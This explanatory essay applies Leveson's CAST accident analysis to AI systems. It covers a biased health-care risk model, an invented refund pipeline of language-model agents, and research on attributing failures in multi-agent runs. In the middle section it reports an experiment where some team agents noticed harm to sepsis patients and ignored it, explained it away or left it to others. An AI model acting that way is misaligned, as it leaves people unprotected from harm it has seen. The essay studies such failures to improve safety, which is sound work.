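Leveson rejects the search for root causes, even for several of them. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, calls it "root cause seduction" because a root cause gives investigators an illusion of control, they fix a symptom, and the same accident happens again. But Leveson is objecting to a narrow definition, in which a root cause is an event in the chain. If a root cause can also be a lasting condition, such as a missing report to the finance manager, much of the disagreement disappears. She does rank causes by how wide a range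 of losses they contribute to, and puts inadequate feedback and poor management of change at the top.

### STPA before an accident, CAST after one

Leveson and her colleagues built two methods on STAMP. Analysts use one of them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for dangers before anything has gone wrong. They map who controls what, then ask how each control action could become unsafe in each of the four ways. Like STAMP, STPA covers accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed", as Leveson puts it in the *STPA Handbook*.

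Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) starts from a loss that has already happened and asks why the existing controls did not prevent it. Leveson's *CAST Handbook* divides the work into five steps, which ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)* summarises:

1. **Assemble basic information.** Define the system and its boundary, the loss, the hazard (the state of the system that led to the loss) and the constraint that would have prevented it. Describe the events without blame, and list the safeguards that existed.
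2. **Model the control structure.** Map the controllers, their control actions and the feedback they received at the time.
3. **Analyse each component.** Establish what each one contributed, what was wrong with its process model, and why its action seemed right at the time.
4. **Look for flaws in the structure as a whole.** These include poor communication, missing safety information, economic pressure, an organisation's culture and changes over time.
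5. **Recommend changes.** Assign someone to each change and arrange feedback that will show whether it worked.

In the third step, Leveson starts with the physical process and works upwards. She treats phrases such as "she should have" as signs of hindsight bias.

Each step also produces questions for the investigators. Leveson wrote her Moerdijk analysis from the official accident report after the investigation had ended. She could no longer obtain much of the information she needed, so in its place she inserted the questions that CAST would have prompted. An investigator of an agent pipeline should therefore begin CAST before the model provider deletes its logs.

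A team that has already done an STPA can reuse its map of the control structure for CAST. It can then check the earlier analysis against the accident. Either the analysts missed the scenario, or they found it but nobody installed an effective control, or the system has changed since the analysis.

### The Software Engineering Institute's health-care case

Walsh and Schulker (2025), of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applied CAST to an AI system in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*. They began with 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms, and concentrated on tangible harms and near misses. They found that 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards covered all 100 incidents.

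The most common losses were injury or death, and property damage, mainly from mobile AI systems that did not keep a minimum distance from people or objects. People also lost freedom, income or benefits, mainly where AI supported decisions in social services, courts and workplaces. Walsh and Schulker note that none of these losses or hazards is specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions that lead to them may be.

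The worked CAST analysis concerns a model that gave patients risk scores to select them for a programme of extra care. Patients above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and doctors evaluated those above the 55th. A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, so Black patients had to be sicker to get in.

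The developers had trained the model to predict insurance claims as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use less care than others with the same illnesses, so the model underestimated their need. Repeatedly asking why would probably uncover this cause quickly. Walsh and Schulker also ask why none of the people involved prevented the error.

| Component | Part in the loss | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
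| Administrators | Approved the model | Could not see how it worked, and had no feedback on its results in use |
| Engineers | Chose insurance claims as the measure of need | Knew little of the medical and social context, had no better measure, and got no feedback |
| Model | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | Predicted future claims, not future needs |
| Doctors | Did not enrol these patients either | Trusted the model, and had a similar bias |

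The last row matters for the repair, because giving doctors the final decision is a safeguard only if they don't share the model's bias. Walsh and Schulker instead recommend using a different measure of need, such as the number of chronic conditions, involving medical experts in the design, and publishing results by group. They also suggest trying other divisions of work, such as having the model audit the doctors' decisions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model's developers had worried explicitly about bias and still did not see it in the measure they chose. Telling them to be more careful would therefore have achieved little.

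The system in this case was a single statistical model inside a human organisation, not a pipeline of language-model agents, so no agent instructed another and no message needed interpretation. The case shows that CAST can produce sensible recommendations for an AI system, but not that another method would have missed them.

### The refund weekend in five steps

Applying CAST to the refund weekend requires information that the shop can get only from interviews. Suppose it has interviewed the employee who wrote the agents' instructions and the finance manager who set the 250-euro limit. Their answers below, like the rest of the case, are invented.

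**Step 1 collects basic information.** The system includes the four agents, the payment tool and these two people, but not the company that supplies the language model. The loss is 3,600 euros. The hazard is a payment order for more than the policy allows, and the constraint is that no such order may be carried out. The description of events includes the fact that the policy agent returned 48 summaries without the 30-day limit, but not the judgment that it should have included the limit.

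The one safeguard, the approval limit, could not have stopped these payments. It lets through any wrongful full refund of up to 250 euros, and so an overpayment of up to 125 euros per order.

**Step 2: the control structure.** Arrows pointing down are control actions, and the arrow pointing up is feedback.

```
Finance manager               Prompt writer
      │                             │
      │ approval limit              │ instructions
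      │                             ▼
      │                       Orchestrator
      │                         │   │   ▲
      │        ┌────────────────┘   │   │ summary,
      │        │ payment order      │   │ amount,
      │        │              tasks │   │ verdict
      ▼        ▼                    ▼   │
     Payment tool             Policy, calculator
                              and checker agents
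```

The prompt writer also writes the instructions for the other three agents. The checker is a controller too, because its verdict determines whether the payment goes ahead. No arrow on the map leads back up to either of the two people.

**Step 3: each component.** An agent's process model is the text in its context window.

| Component | Unsafe control action | Process model | Why it seemed right |
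|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | Did not ask for approval | The amount and the 250-euro limit | The amount was below the limit |
| Checker | Did not stop the payment | The amount and the calculation, but not the policy or the return date | Its instructions covered only the arithmetic |
| Orchestrator | Ordered the payment | A summary promising a full refund, and the verdict "passed" | Its instructions were to pay once the checker had passed the amount |
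| Prompt writer | Gave no agent the job of comparing the amount with the policy | Believed that the summaries were complete | All the test orders had been returned on time |
| Finance manager | Left the limit at 250 euros | Believed that somebody still compared each refund with the policy | Had set the limit when employees handled refunds |

The policy and calculator agents are not controllers on this map. They supply the orchestrator's feedback, and on 36 orders that feedback was wrong.

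In step 4, the investigator examines the structure as a whole. Under the checker's instructions, the verdict "passed" meant that the arithmetic was right, but the orchestrator treated it as meaning that the refund was right. An investigator who reads either agent's instructions alone will find nothing wrong with them.

The second flaw appeared when agents took over refunds from employees. The employees knew the policy and noticed wrong amounts, although no procedure required them to check. The agents followed only the written procedure, so this check disappeared. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its environment.

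**Step 5: recommendations.** Each change needs an owner and a way to find out whether it works.

| Change | Owner | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the highest allowed refund in ordinary code and block anything above it | Engineer responsible for the payment tool | Number of blocked payments per day |
| Give the checker the policy and the return date, and have it report what it compared | Prompt writer | Share of deliberately wrong test refunds that it stops |
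| Compare refunds paid with refunds owed every evening | Finance manager | Time from the first overpayment to its discovery |
| List the unwritten checks before agents take over a task | Head of the department concerned | Checks found missing after the handover |

The evening comparison would have helped even with the agents unchanged. If half of the overpayments happened on Saturday, a report that night could have prevented the other 18 and saved 1,800 euros.

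The fishbone diagram and the branching version of five whys included neither the ambiguous verdict nor the lost check. But the interview answers are invented, so this isn't evidence that CAST finds more than those methods. A good team could have asked the same people the same questions without using CAST.

### An experiment on assigned responsibility

The CAST analysis suggests giving one agent the job that nobody had. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested changes of this kind. It compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models, on tasks where no solution could meet both the safety goal and the business goal.

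In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested the program on 100 patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of the cases at an average cost of no more than 1,000 dollars per patient. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14 of the 100 patients, and the agents had to choose between the two goals. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

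Each team had a project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team scored about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

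Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Some agents that noticed the harm ignored it, explained it away or left it to others.

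To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers calculated the difference in safety scores before and after accounting for the three behaviours. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 3.9 points. The behaviours therefore accounted for

(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84 percent

of the gap. The table applies the same calculation to the changes that raised the teams' scores.

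| Change to the team | Gain in safety score (points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 | 74% |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document together | 31.8 | 62% |

The 84 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers observed the three behaviours but did not vary them experimentally, so runs in which an agent attempted a fix may have differed in other ways too. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's result, although its instructions required a quotation for every label. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

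The safety lead provides better evidence, because the researchers assigned that role themselves. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any file. This worked well on three of the five models and unevenly on the other two. Together, the safety lead and the document brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents on all five. The group chat helped less, and its average gain could be due to chance.

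Several similar-sounding changes did not reliably close the gap. They included telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, and having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A duty shared by all eight coders was apparently not enough. The lead was responsible for the whole program and had the power to change it, which resembles Leveson's requirement that responsibility come with authority.

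In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made unethical requests. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, according to a language model that graded the proposals.

For the refund shop, these results suggest that one well-informed checker that can stop a payment is better than several checkers with a general duty to be careful. The comparison is limited because all the models were from one company and the safety score doesn't penalise unnecessary treatment, so a sepsis program that treated everybody would score perfectly.

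### Adapting CAST to controllers that are language models

STAMP assumes that each controller follows a rule for choosing its actions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways a rule can be inadequate: people specified it badly, they implemented it badly, or the process has changed and the rule no longer suits it. With conventional software, an engineer can read the code to find out which of these happened. An agent's written instructions are only part of its rule, and nobody can read the rest, which comes from training. Kroll and colleagues therefore ask whether STAMP's tools need to change for systems that learn from examples.

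The shop can measure the calculator's rule instead of reading it, by giving the calculator the same incomplete summary 100 times and counting how often it returns the full price. This brings back probabilities, which STAMP was partly meant to avoid because the probabilities of accidents are so hard to estimate. Estimating them is much easier for a single step that costs a few cents to repeat, but the result applies only to inputs like the ones tested.

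The process model is easier to examine in an agent than in a person. If the trace contains full inputs, an investigator can read exactly what the checker received on Saturday afternoon, whereas a human checker would have to remember what they saw. But the input does not show how the agent interpreted it.

Control actions can also be misinterpreted. Unlike a command to close a valve, "Check the amount" has more than one meaning, since it could refer to the arithmetic or the policy. An agent can therefore receive the message word for word and still not do what was intended. The analyst should record what the instruction's author meant, the exact text, and what the agent then did. In the checker's case, the author's belief about the summaries explains a gap that the text alone does not.

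An agent can also be both a controller and a controlled process. The orchestrator directs three agents and takes directions from the prompt writer. Barrett and colleagues point out this double role, but their framework covers only a human who controls a system containing AI, and leaves interactions among several agents for later work. On the refund map, the policy agent reports to the orchestrator. In practice, the calculator took the rule it applied from the policy agent's summary, so the policy agent acted as a controller even though that wasn't its assigned role. An analyst who draws the map from job descriptions will miss the arrow from the policy agent to the calculator, so it is safer to check which outputs changed which agents' actions.

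Finally, the structure may change during a run, because an orchestrator can create, reassign or skip agents. If the refund orchestrator had paid ten of the orders without calling the checker, a diagram of the intended design would show a check that never took place in those runs. The shop should therefore draw the intended structure once, reconstruct the actual one from each trace, and treat any difference between them as a finding.

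### Whether CAST is worth the effort

The most obvious objection is the effort required. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) responds to this objection for STPA by citing a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They identified defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight and concerns STPA, not CAST, applied to a system that was not a pipeline of agents.

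CAST may not be worth its cost after a small loss. Two people working on the refund weekend for a week, at 50 euros an hour, would cost the shop 4,000 euros, more than it lost. The analysis is worth the money only if the overpayments would have continued or the shop has other pipelines with the same flaws. Mylius recommends matching the effort to the severity of the possible harm and starting with the losses that matter most. He also expects language models to take over part of the work, though he cites research that describes their use in safety arguments as experimental for now.

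Critics may also find the method subjective, since two analysts can draw different maps of the same system. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best available tool where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. That reply suits advanced AI systems with no record of disasters, but it is less convincing for a pipeline that handles 120 orders in a weekend, because the shop can measure much of what the analysts would otherwise estimate.

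The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Kroll and colleagues warn that an analysis is valid only within its own frame. The refund analysis left out the company that supplies the model. If that company had released an update on Friday that shortened summaries, the analyst would have completed all five steps without asking why the shop received no warning. Walsh and Schulker drew their boundary around the health-care system, and their map includes insurance claims as data but no insurers or regulators. Five whys has the same weakness, but in CAST the analyst at least writes down the boundary in the first step, so a colleague can challenge it.

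Kroll and colleagues argue that the more detailed the model inside the frame, the greater the risk that people mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. The tables for the refund weekend look complete, but they contain no evidence that a checker with the full policy would stop a wrong payment, so the shop would have to test that. Even a month without wrong payments after the changes would be weak evidence if few customers returned goods late.

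Adding controls can make matters worse by making the system more complex, an objection associated with the sociologist Charles Perrow. Leveson's answer, which Kroll and colleagues accept, is to derive each control from an explicit model of the system and to remove the hazard altogether where possible. A hard cap on refunds comes closer to removing the hazard than a second checker does, because the checker is another agent that can misread its instructions.

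The weakest part of the case for CAST is the lack of comparisons with simpler methods. In April 2026, Leveson wrote that scientific evaluations of the new tools and comparisons with traditional ones "are beginning". Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found the causes he identified, and Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with alternatives.

An EU exercise in 2016 and 2017 applied several methods to the Moerdijk explosion. The methods have different aims, according to a team summary from the Joint Research Centre (2018). STEP, which puts events on a timeline, is meant for use during an investigation. AcciMap covers the levels of an organisation and its surroundings, up to government, and CAST is meant to model all the factors and how they interact. Comparing the methods on one accident can show how their results differ, but not which method would prevent more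 accidents.

Nobody appears to have run such a comparison on a pipeline of language-model agents. The experiment with safety leads supports a kind of recommendation that CAST tends to produce, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not use CAST to arrive at it. A fair test would give several teams the same traces, have some use CAST and others a branching series of whys, and compare how well their repairs work on new orders. Agent pipelines are a good place to try this because repeating a refund costs far less than repeating a chemical explosion. Re-runs could measure the effect of new instructions for the checker, but testing the evening report would require real employees, because the report helps only if somebody reads it and stops the payments.

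## When no single agent or step is to blame

The CAST analysis of the refund weekend found five components that contributed to the loss. Most research on agent pipelines has a narrower goal, called failure attribution, which is to identify the one agent and the one step responsible for a failed run. Engineers can act on such an answer immediately, and researchers can count how often a method gets it right. But researchers have defined the responsible step differently, and which agent is blamed for a given run can depend on the definition.

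### Three definitions of the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When benchmark together with the definition that later work has largely adopted. They write *Z*(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and *Z*(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. For a mistake by agent *i* at step *t*, they imagine the run τᵢₜ, in which that agent acts correctly at step *t*, everything before it stays the same and the later steps follow from the correction. The decisive errors are

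*C*(τ) = {(*i*, *t*) : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τᵢₜ) = 0}

If there are several, the one with the smallest *t* counts as the cause of the failure.

In this definition, the actions after the correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which could mean either that the other agents simply react to the corrected message or that they make no further mistakes. The difference matters when a run contains two independent errors.

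In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest step at which it becomes inevitable, taking the agents' roles into account. If a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch an earlier mistake, the system can still recover, so the responsible step is the one where that agent fails to catch it. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later doesn't notice, so they attribute the failure to the verifier.

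The formal version leaves out the roles. Under it, a failure is inevitable at step *t* if every valid continuation from there fails. Taken literally, this is too strict for language models, because a failure doesn't count as inevitable if an agent would notice the error even once in a thousand runs. An annotator therefore has to judge whether anyone could still reasonably expect a recovery.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Who&When rule when correcting one step is enough to rescue the run. When several errors contribute and no single correction is enough, it chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most.

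### The refund order under each definition

In the original refund order, a complete summary would have led to the right amount, so the policy agent's omission is the decisive error under the Who&When and DCFA definitions. Under TraceElephant's formal definition, the decisive error comes later, when the calculator returns 200 euros, because only then is failure inevitable. With the frequencies supposed for the five-whys tree, the calculator still got the amount right in 12 of the 48 orders with an incomplete summary. But whenever it returned 200 euros, the shop overpaid, because the checker looked only at the arithmetic.

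Now suppose the shop had told the checker to compare each amount with the policy, and the checker passed the 200 euros anyway. TraceElephant's definition then leads to the checker, while the other two definitions still lead to the policy agent.

In a third version of the order, the policy agent omits the limit, and the orchestrator then gives the calculator a price of 240 euros instead of 200. The shop pays 240 euros, which is 140 too much.

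| Correction | Refund paid | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 euros | 140 euros |
| Summary only | 120 euros | 20 euros |
| Price only | 200 euros | 100 euros |
| Both | 100 euros | 0 euros |

Neither correction alone produces the right refund. If the later agents simply react to a correction, this run has no decisive error as Who&When defines it. Under DCFA's definition, the policy agent is responsible, because correcting the summary removes 120 euros of the overpayment and correcting the price removes only 40. The orchestrator is responsible under TraceElephant's definition, because a calculator that has only the wrong price can't arrive at 100 euros.

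| Version of the refund order | Who&When | TraceElephant | DCFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Policy agent | Calculator | Policy agent |
| Checker had the job of comparing the amount with the policy | Policy agent | Checker | Policy agent |
| Orchestrator also passed on a wrong price | None | Orchestrator | Policy agent |

None of the definitions can be used to trace the failure to the prompt writer or the finance manager, because their decisions came before the run and are not steps in it.

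DCFA's definition also differs from what the method calculates. Wang and colleagues do not re-run the system. A language model writes a corrected version of the run and predicts the outcome with the first *i* steps corrected and the rest unchanged. *S*(*i*) is the similarity between this predicted outcome and the right answer, and step *i* scores

Δ*S*(*i*) = *S*(*i*) − *S*(*i* − 1)

This estimates the effect of correcting a step when everything before it is already right. In the third refund order, correcting the price alone removes 40 euros, but correcting it once the summary is complete removes only 20.

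### Four hard cases

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of debugging by re-running, reviewed the labels of 29 Who&When runs in which Magentic-One answered general questions, and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. Of those 14 runs, nine contained several attempts at the task, five had unclear coordination between agents, and seven had no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

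**Several attempts in one run.** When a plan fails, an orchestrator often makes a new one. In one run, the agents had to find a picture from August 2015 in NASA's online astronomy archive. They scrolled through the archive, then tried a calendar, then tried to use the pattern in its web addresses. Each attempt can have its own decisive error, and choosing the earliest tends to put the blame on the first attempt even when a later one came closer to success. In another run, the third attempt found half of the answer and the fourth reached the limit on rounds. That run's failure is labelled at a step in the first attempt where Ma and colleagues saw no obvious error.

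A failure can begin with an unclear instruction that another agent then carries out badly. During the NASA search, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Something similar could have happened in the refund pipeline if the orchestrator had asked for "the rule in one sentence" without mentioning that the return was late. The orchestrator would have acted first, but whether its request was a mistake depends on how much one expects a competent policy agent to work out for itself.

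Either a complete summary or a checker that knew the policy would have prevented the original overpayment. The Who&When rule selects the earlier repair, the summary, although the better checker would prevent a wider range of errors.

Sometimes two errors must both be fixed. The order with the wrong price is a constructed example, but Wang and colleagues describe a similar case from Who&When, in which agents had to find a missing character in a program written in Unlambda, a minimalist programming language. The browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant agent made up a solution from them at step 12. In their analysis, a language model predicted that correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped without resolving the failure, and that correcting step 12 would have helped most. They did not test this prediction by running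 the system again.

The last two cases are old problems in the theory of actual causation, which deals with what caused a particular event. The simplest test, also used on the Medicare form, is whether the event would have happened without the suspected cause. This test works for the original refund order but fails for the order with the wrong price, because each error is enough to make the refund amount wrong, so removing only one would not correct it.

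Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl (2005) solve this by letting the investigator change other conditions too. An error is a cause if correcting it would change the outcome under some suitable setting of the other conditions. With the right price, whether the refund is correct depends on the summary, so the omission is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the wrong price. Halpern and Hana Chockler also proposed a degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before correcting the error would change the outcome. The omission and the wrong price get 1/2 each. In the original order, the omission and the narrow check both get 1. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so nobody has to choose between the two causes.

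Some tools for agents borrow from this theory. *CausalFlow* (2026) cites Halpern and Pearl but uses a version close to the simple test. It replaces one step, re-runs what follows and checks whether the outcome changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) adds a Shapley estimate for steps that interact, which averages the effect of correcting a step over the different orders in which the steps could be corrected. In the wrong-price example, this would assign 110 of the 140 euros to the summary and 30 to the price.

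### How far experts agree

Three experts labelled the Who&When runs, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. They discussed the uncertain ones until they agreed. But the written guidelines of Zhang and colleagues differ from their formal definition, which requires the earliest decisive error. If several agents made mistakes, annotators were to choose the agent with the "most serious mistake" and then that agent's first mistake. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose an agent. The annotators could therefore all agree on a label that did not meet the formal definition.

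Uncertain labels also affect models' scores. In the review by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5 named the step that annotators had labelled in 7 percent of attempts on the 14 uncertain runs and 53 percent on the other 15. GPT-4o did so in 24 and 44 percent. GPT-5 could have scored lower than the older GPT-4o on the uncertain runs because it found better answers than the annotators did, but 14 runs are too few to tell.

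The gap probably overstates the effect of bad labels. Ma and colleagues noticed the problem while comparing the models' answers with the labels, so they may have looked more closely at runs where the two disagreed. The other 15 runs also seem to have been easier. In five of them, the labelled step was an error caused by a content filter, which is much easier to spot than a poor choice of search strategy.

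Chen and colleagues report first-round agreement on TraceElephant's labels of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, which is respectable but not high. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Chen and colleagues also describe the traces as divided equally among the three annotators in that round, so it is unclear how many traces more than one person labelled.

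*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest disagreement between annotators, on a benchmark called MP-Bench. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently annotated the same 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a failure, all three marked 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent and only one marked 56.1 percent. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases.

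However, the experts had to mark every incorrect action, not just the one that decided the outcome. Two experts could agree on the decisive error and still differ on whether five other steps were clumsy or wrong. The 60 percent figure is strong evidence that experts have different standards for what counts as a mistake, but it doesn't measure how often they disagree about the cause of a failure.

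### Should there be a single label?

The reasons for using single labels are mainly practical. A single label gives an engineer a place to start, and it makes scoring easy because a method's answer either matches the label or doesn't. Zhang and colleagues also found labels more useful in aggregate than one at a time. On the Magentic-One runs, their three automatic methods usually picked the wrong step, but all three correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. New methods, including the one in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), still try to predict a single label.

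Combining results across many failures cancels out random mistakes but not a bias in the rule used to assign blame. The earliest-step rule would assign all 36 overpaid orders to the policy agent and none to the checker.

Ma and colleagues consider attributing a failure to a single step "often ill-posed", because several different repairs can each fix the same run. They would rather measure whether a repair works, whereas In and colleagues keep human labels but want a ranked set of them, with a reason for each.

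*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that someone who reads a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. This objection applies to both single and ranked labels. By this argument, even a step that all three experts marked is only a better-supported guess. The paper describes one alternative, a benchmark called Who&When Pro, whose makers replayed recorded runs with one inserted error, so they knew the cause of each failure. This produced 12,326 labels. But a benchmark built from single inserted errors is poorly suited to testing how a method copes with failures that have several causes.

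The dispute matters less for repairs, because the refund shop can list every step whose correction would probably have helped and start with the easiest fix. It matters a great deal for comparing methods, because a benchmark with one label per run counts any other reasonable answer as an error.

### Scoring a ranked set of causes

MP-Bench ranks the steps in each log by the share of experts who marked them. A model analyses the same log three times, and the share of its analyses that name a step gives a second ranking. In and colleagues compare the two with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from research on search engines. A list earns

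DCG = Σ *g*ₖ / log₂(*k* + 1)

where *g*ₖ is the value of the step in place *k*, which rises with the share of experts who marked it. Dividing by the DCG of the perfect list gives a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose all three experts mark the policy agent's summary, two mark the checker's approval and one marks the calculator's amount. A model puts the checker first and the summary second, and leaves out the calculator. If the value of a step is simply the share of experts, the model scores

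(0.67 + 1 × 0.63) / (1 + 0.67 × 0.63 + 0.33 × 0.50) ≈ 0.82

On a benchmark whose only label was the summary, the model's first choice would score 0.

The table shows results for the first five places, using a version of the measure that gives extra weight to steps the experts agreed on.

| Model | Magentic-One runs | Captain-Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
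| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Combining one analysis from each of three different models worked better than combining three analyses from the same model. The best combination reached 0.50 on the Magentic-One runs. In and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models' complementary perspectives, but averaging out their individual mistakes could have the same effect.

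Most of these scores are far above random, whereas models had scored close to random on Who&When. In and colleagues attribute the earlier results to the assumption of a single right answer, not to a lack of ability. Their experiment can't establish this, because it changed several things at once. The models were newer than most of those tested on Who&When, the measure gave partial credit, and the task was to find all errors instead of only the decisive one. Finding errors is probably easier, since it doesn't require predicting what would have happened without them.

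There is better evidence that Who&When's prompts led it to understate what models can do. Ma and colleagues kept the single labels and changed only the prompt, numbering the steps in the log and adding the annotators' guidelines. GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose from 6 to 24 percent. Without the step numbers, 13.8 percent of its answers had named a step beyond the end of the log. Ambiguity does not explain all the remaining errors either, since GPT-5 still missed the labelled step in almost half of its attempts on the runs with clear labels.

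A direct test would take fairly little work. The three MP-Bench experts could each choose one decisive step per log, and the researchers could then score the same model answers against both the single labels and the ranked lists. If models missed the single label mainly where the experts disagreed, In and colleagues would be right about the cause of the low scores. If models also missed it where all three experts had chosen the same step, the low scores would reflect the models' errors.

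## Finding the faulty step from the transcript

Reading a long transcript by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using another language model, usually called a judge. Given the task and the transcript of a failed run, the judge predicts which agent was responsible and which error was decisive. Testing that prediction requires changing the run and checking the result.

### Three ways to read a failed run

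Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures on Who&When. In the simplest, the judge gets the whole transcript at once and must name the agent and the step at fault.

The judge can also read the transcript one step at a time. At each step, it uses that step and everything before it to decide whether the decisive error is there. It stops when it answers yes.

In a binary search, the judge decides whether the error is in the first or second half of the transcript. It then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

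The procedures differ in cost. For a transcript of 30 equally long steps, the judge would have to read the following amounts:

| Procedure | Calls to the judge | Steps read, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 1 | 30 |
| One step at a time | up to 30 | up to 465 |
| Binary search | 5 | up to 59 |

A judge that reads the whole transcript at once often picks a consequence of the error instead of the error itself. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 on the complete transcripts of 311 failed runs by an agent that plays a text game. GPT-4.1 named the wrong step in 128 runs, and in 87 of these it chose a step after the real error. Claude Sonnet 5 named the wrong step in 133 runs and chose a step after the real error in 105 of them. Half of these late answers were at least eight steps late, so an engineer who doubts a judge's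 answer should check earlier steps first.

A judge that reads one step at a time can't use later steps as evidence, and it may raise a false alarm at each sound step. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound steps, it would stop too early in 64 percent of the runs whose error is at step 21 (1 − 0.95²⁰).

In a binary search, the judge can't recover from a wrong decision. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each of five decisions therefore finds the faulty step in only about a third of runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

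A judge given only the agents' outputs from the refund order would probably blame the calculator under all three procedures, especially if the judge was also told that the correct amount was 100 euros.

### Scores on Who&When in 2025 and 2026

The 184 failures in Who&When come from 127 systems. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 126 were runs by Captain-Agent and 58 were runs by Magentic-One. Captain-Agent assembles a new team for each task, which presumably explains why there are so many systems. Its transcripts average 9 steps, while Magentic-One's average 29.

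In 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the faulty agent and 14.2 percent for identifying the faulty step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Reading the whole transcript at once worked best for finding the agent, while reading it one step at a time worked best for finding the step.

Models have improved a lot since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent ones on the same benchmark:

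| Model | Short: agent accuracy | Short: step accuracy | Long: agent accuracy | Long: step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

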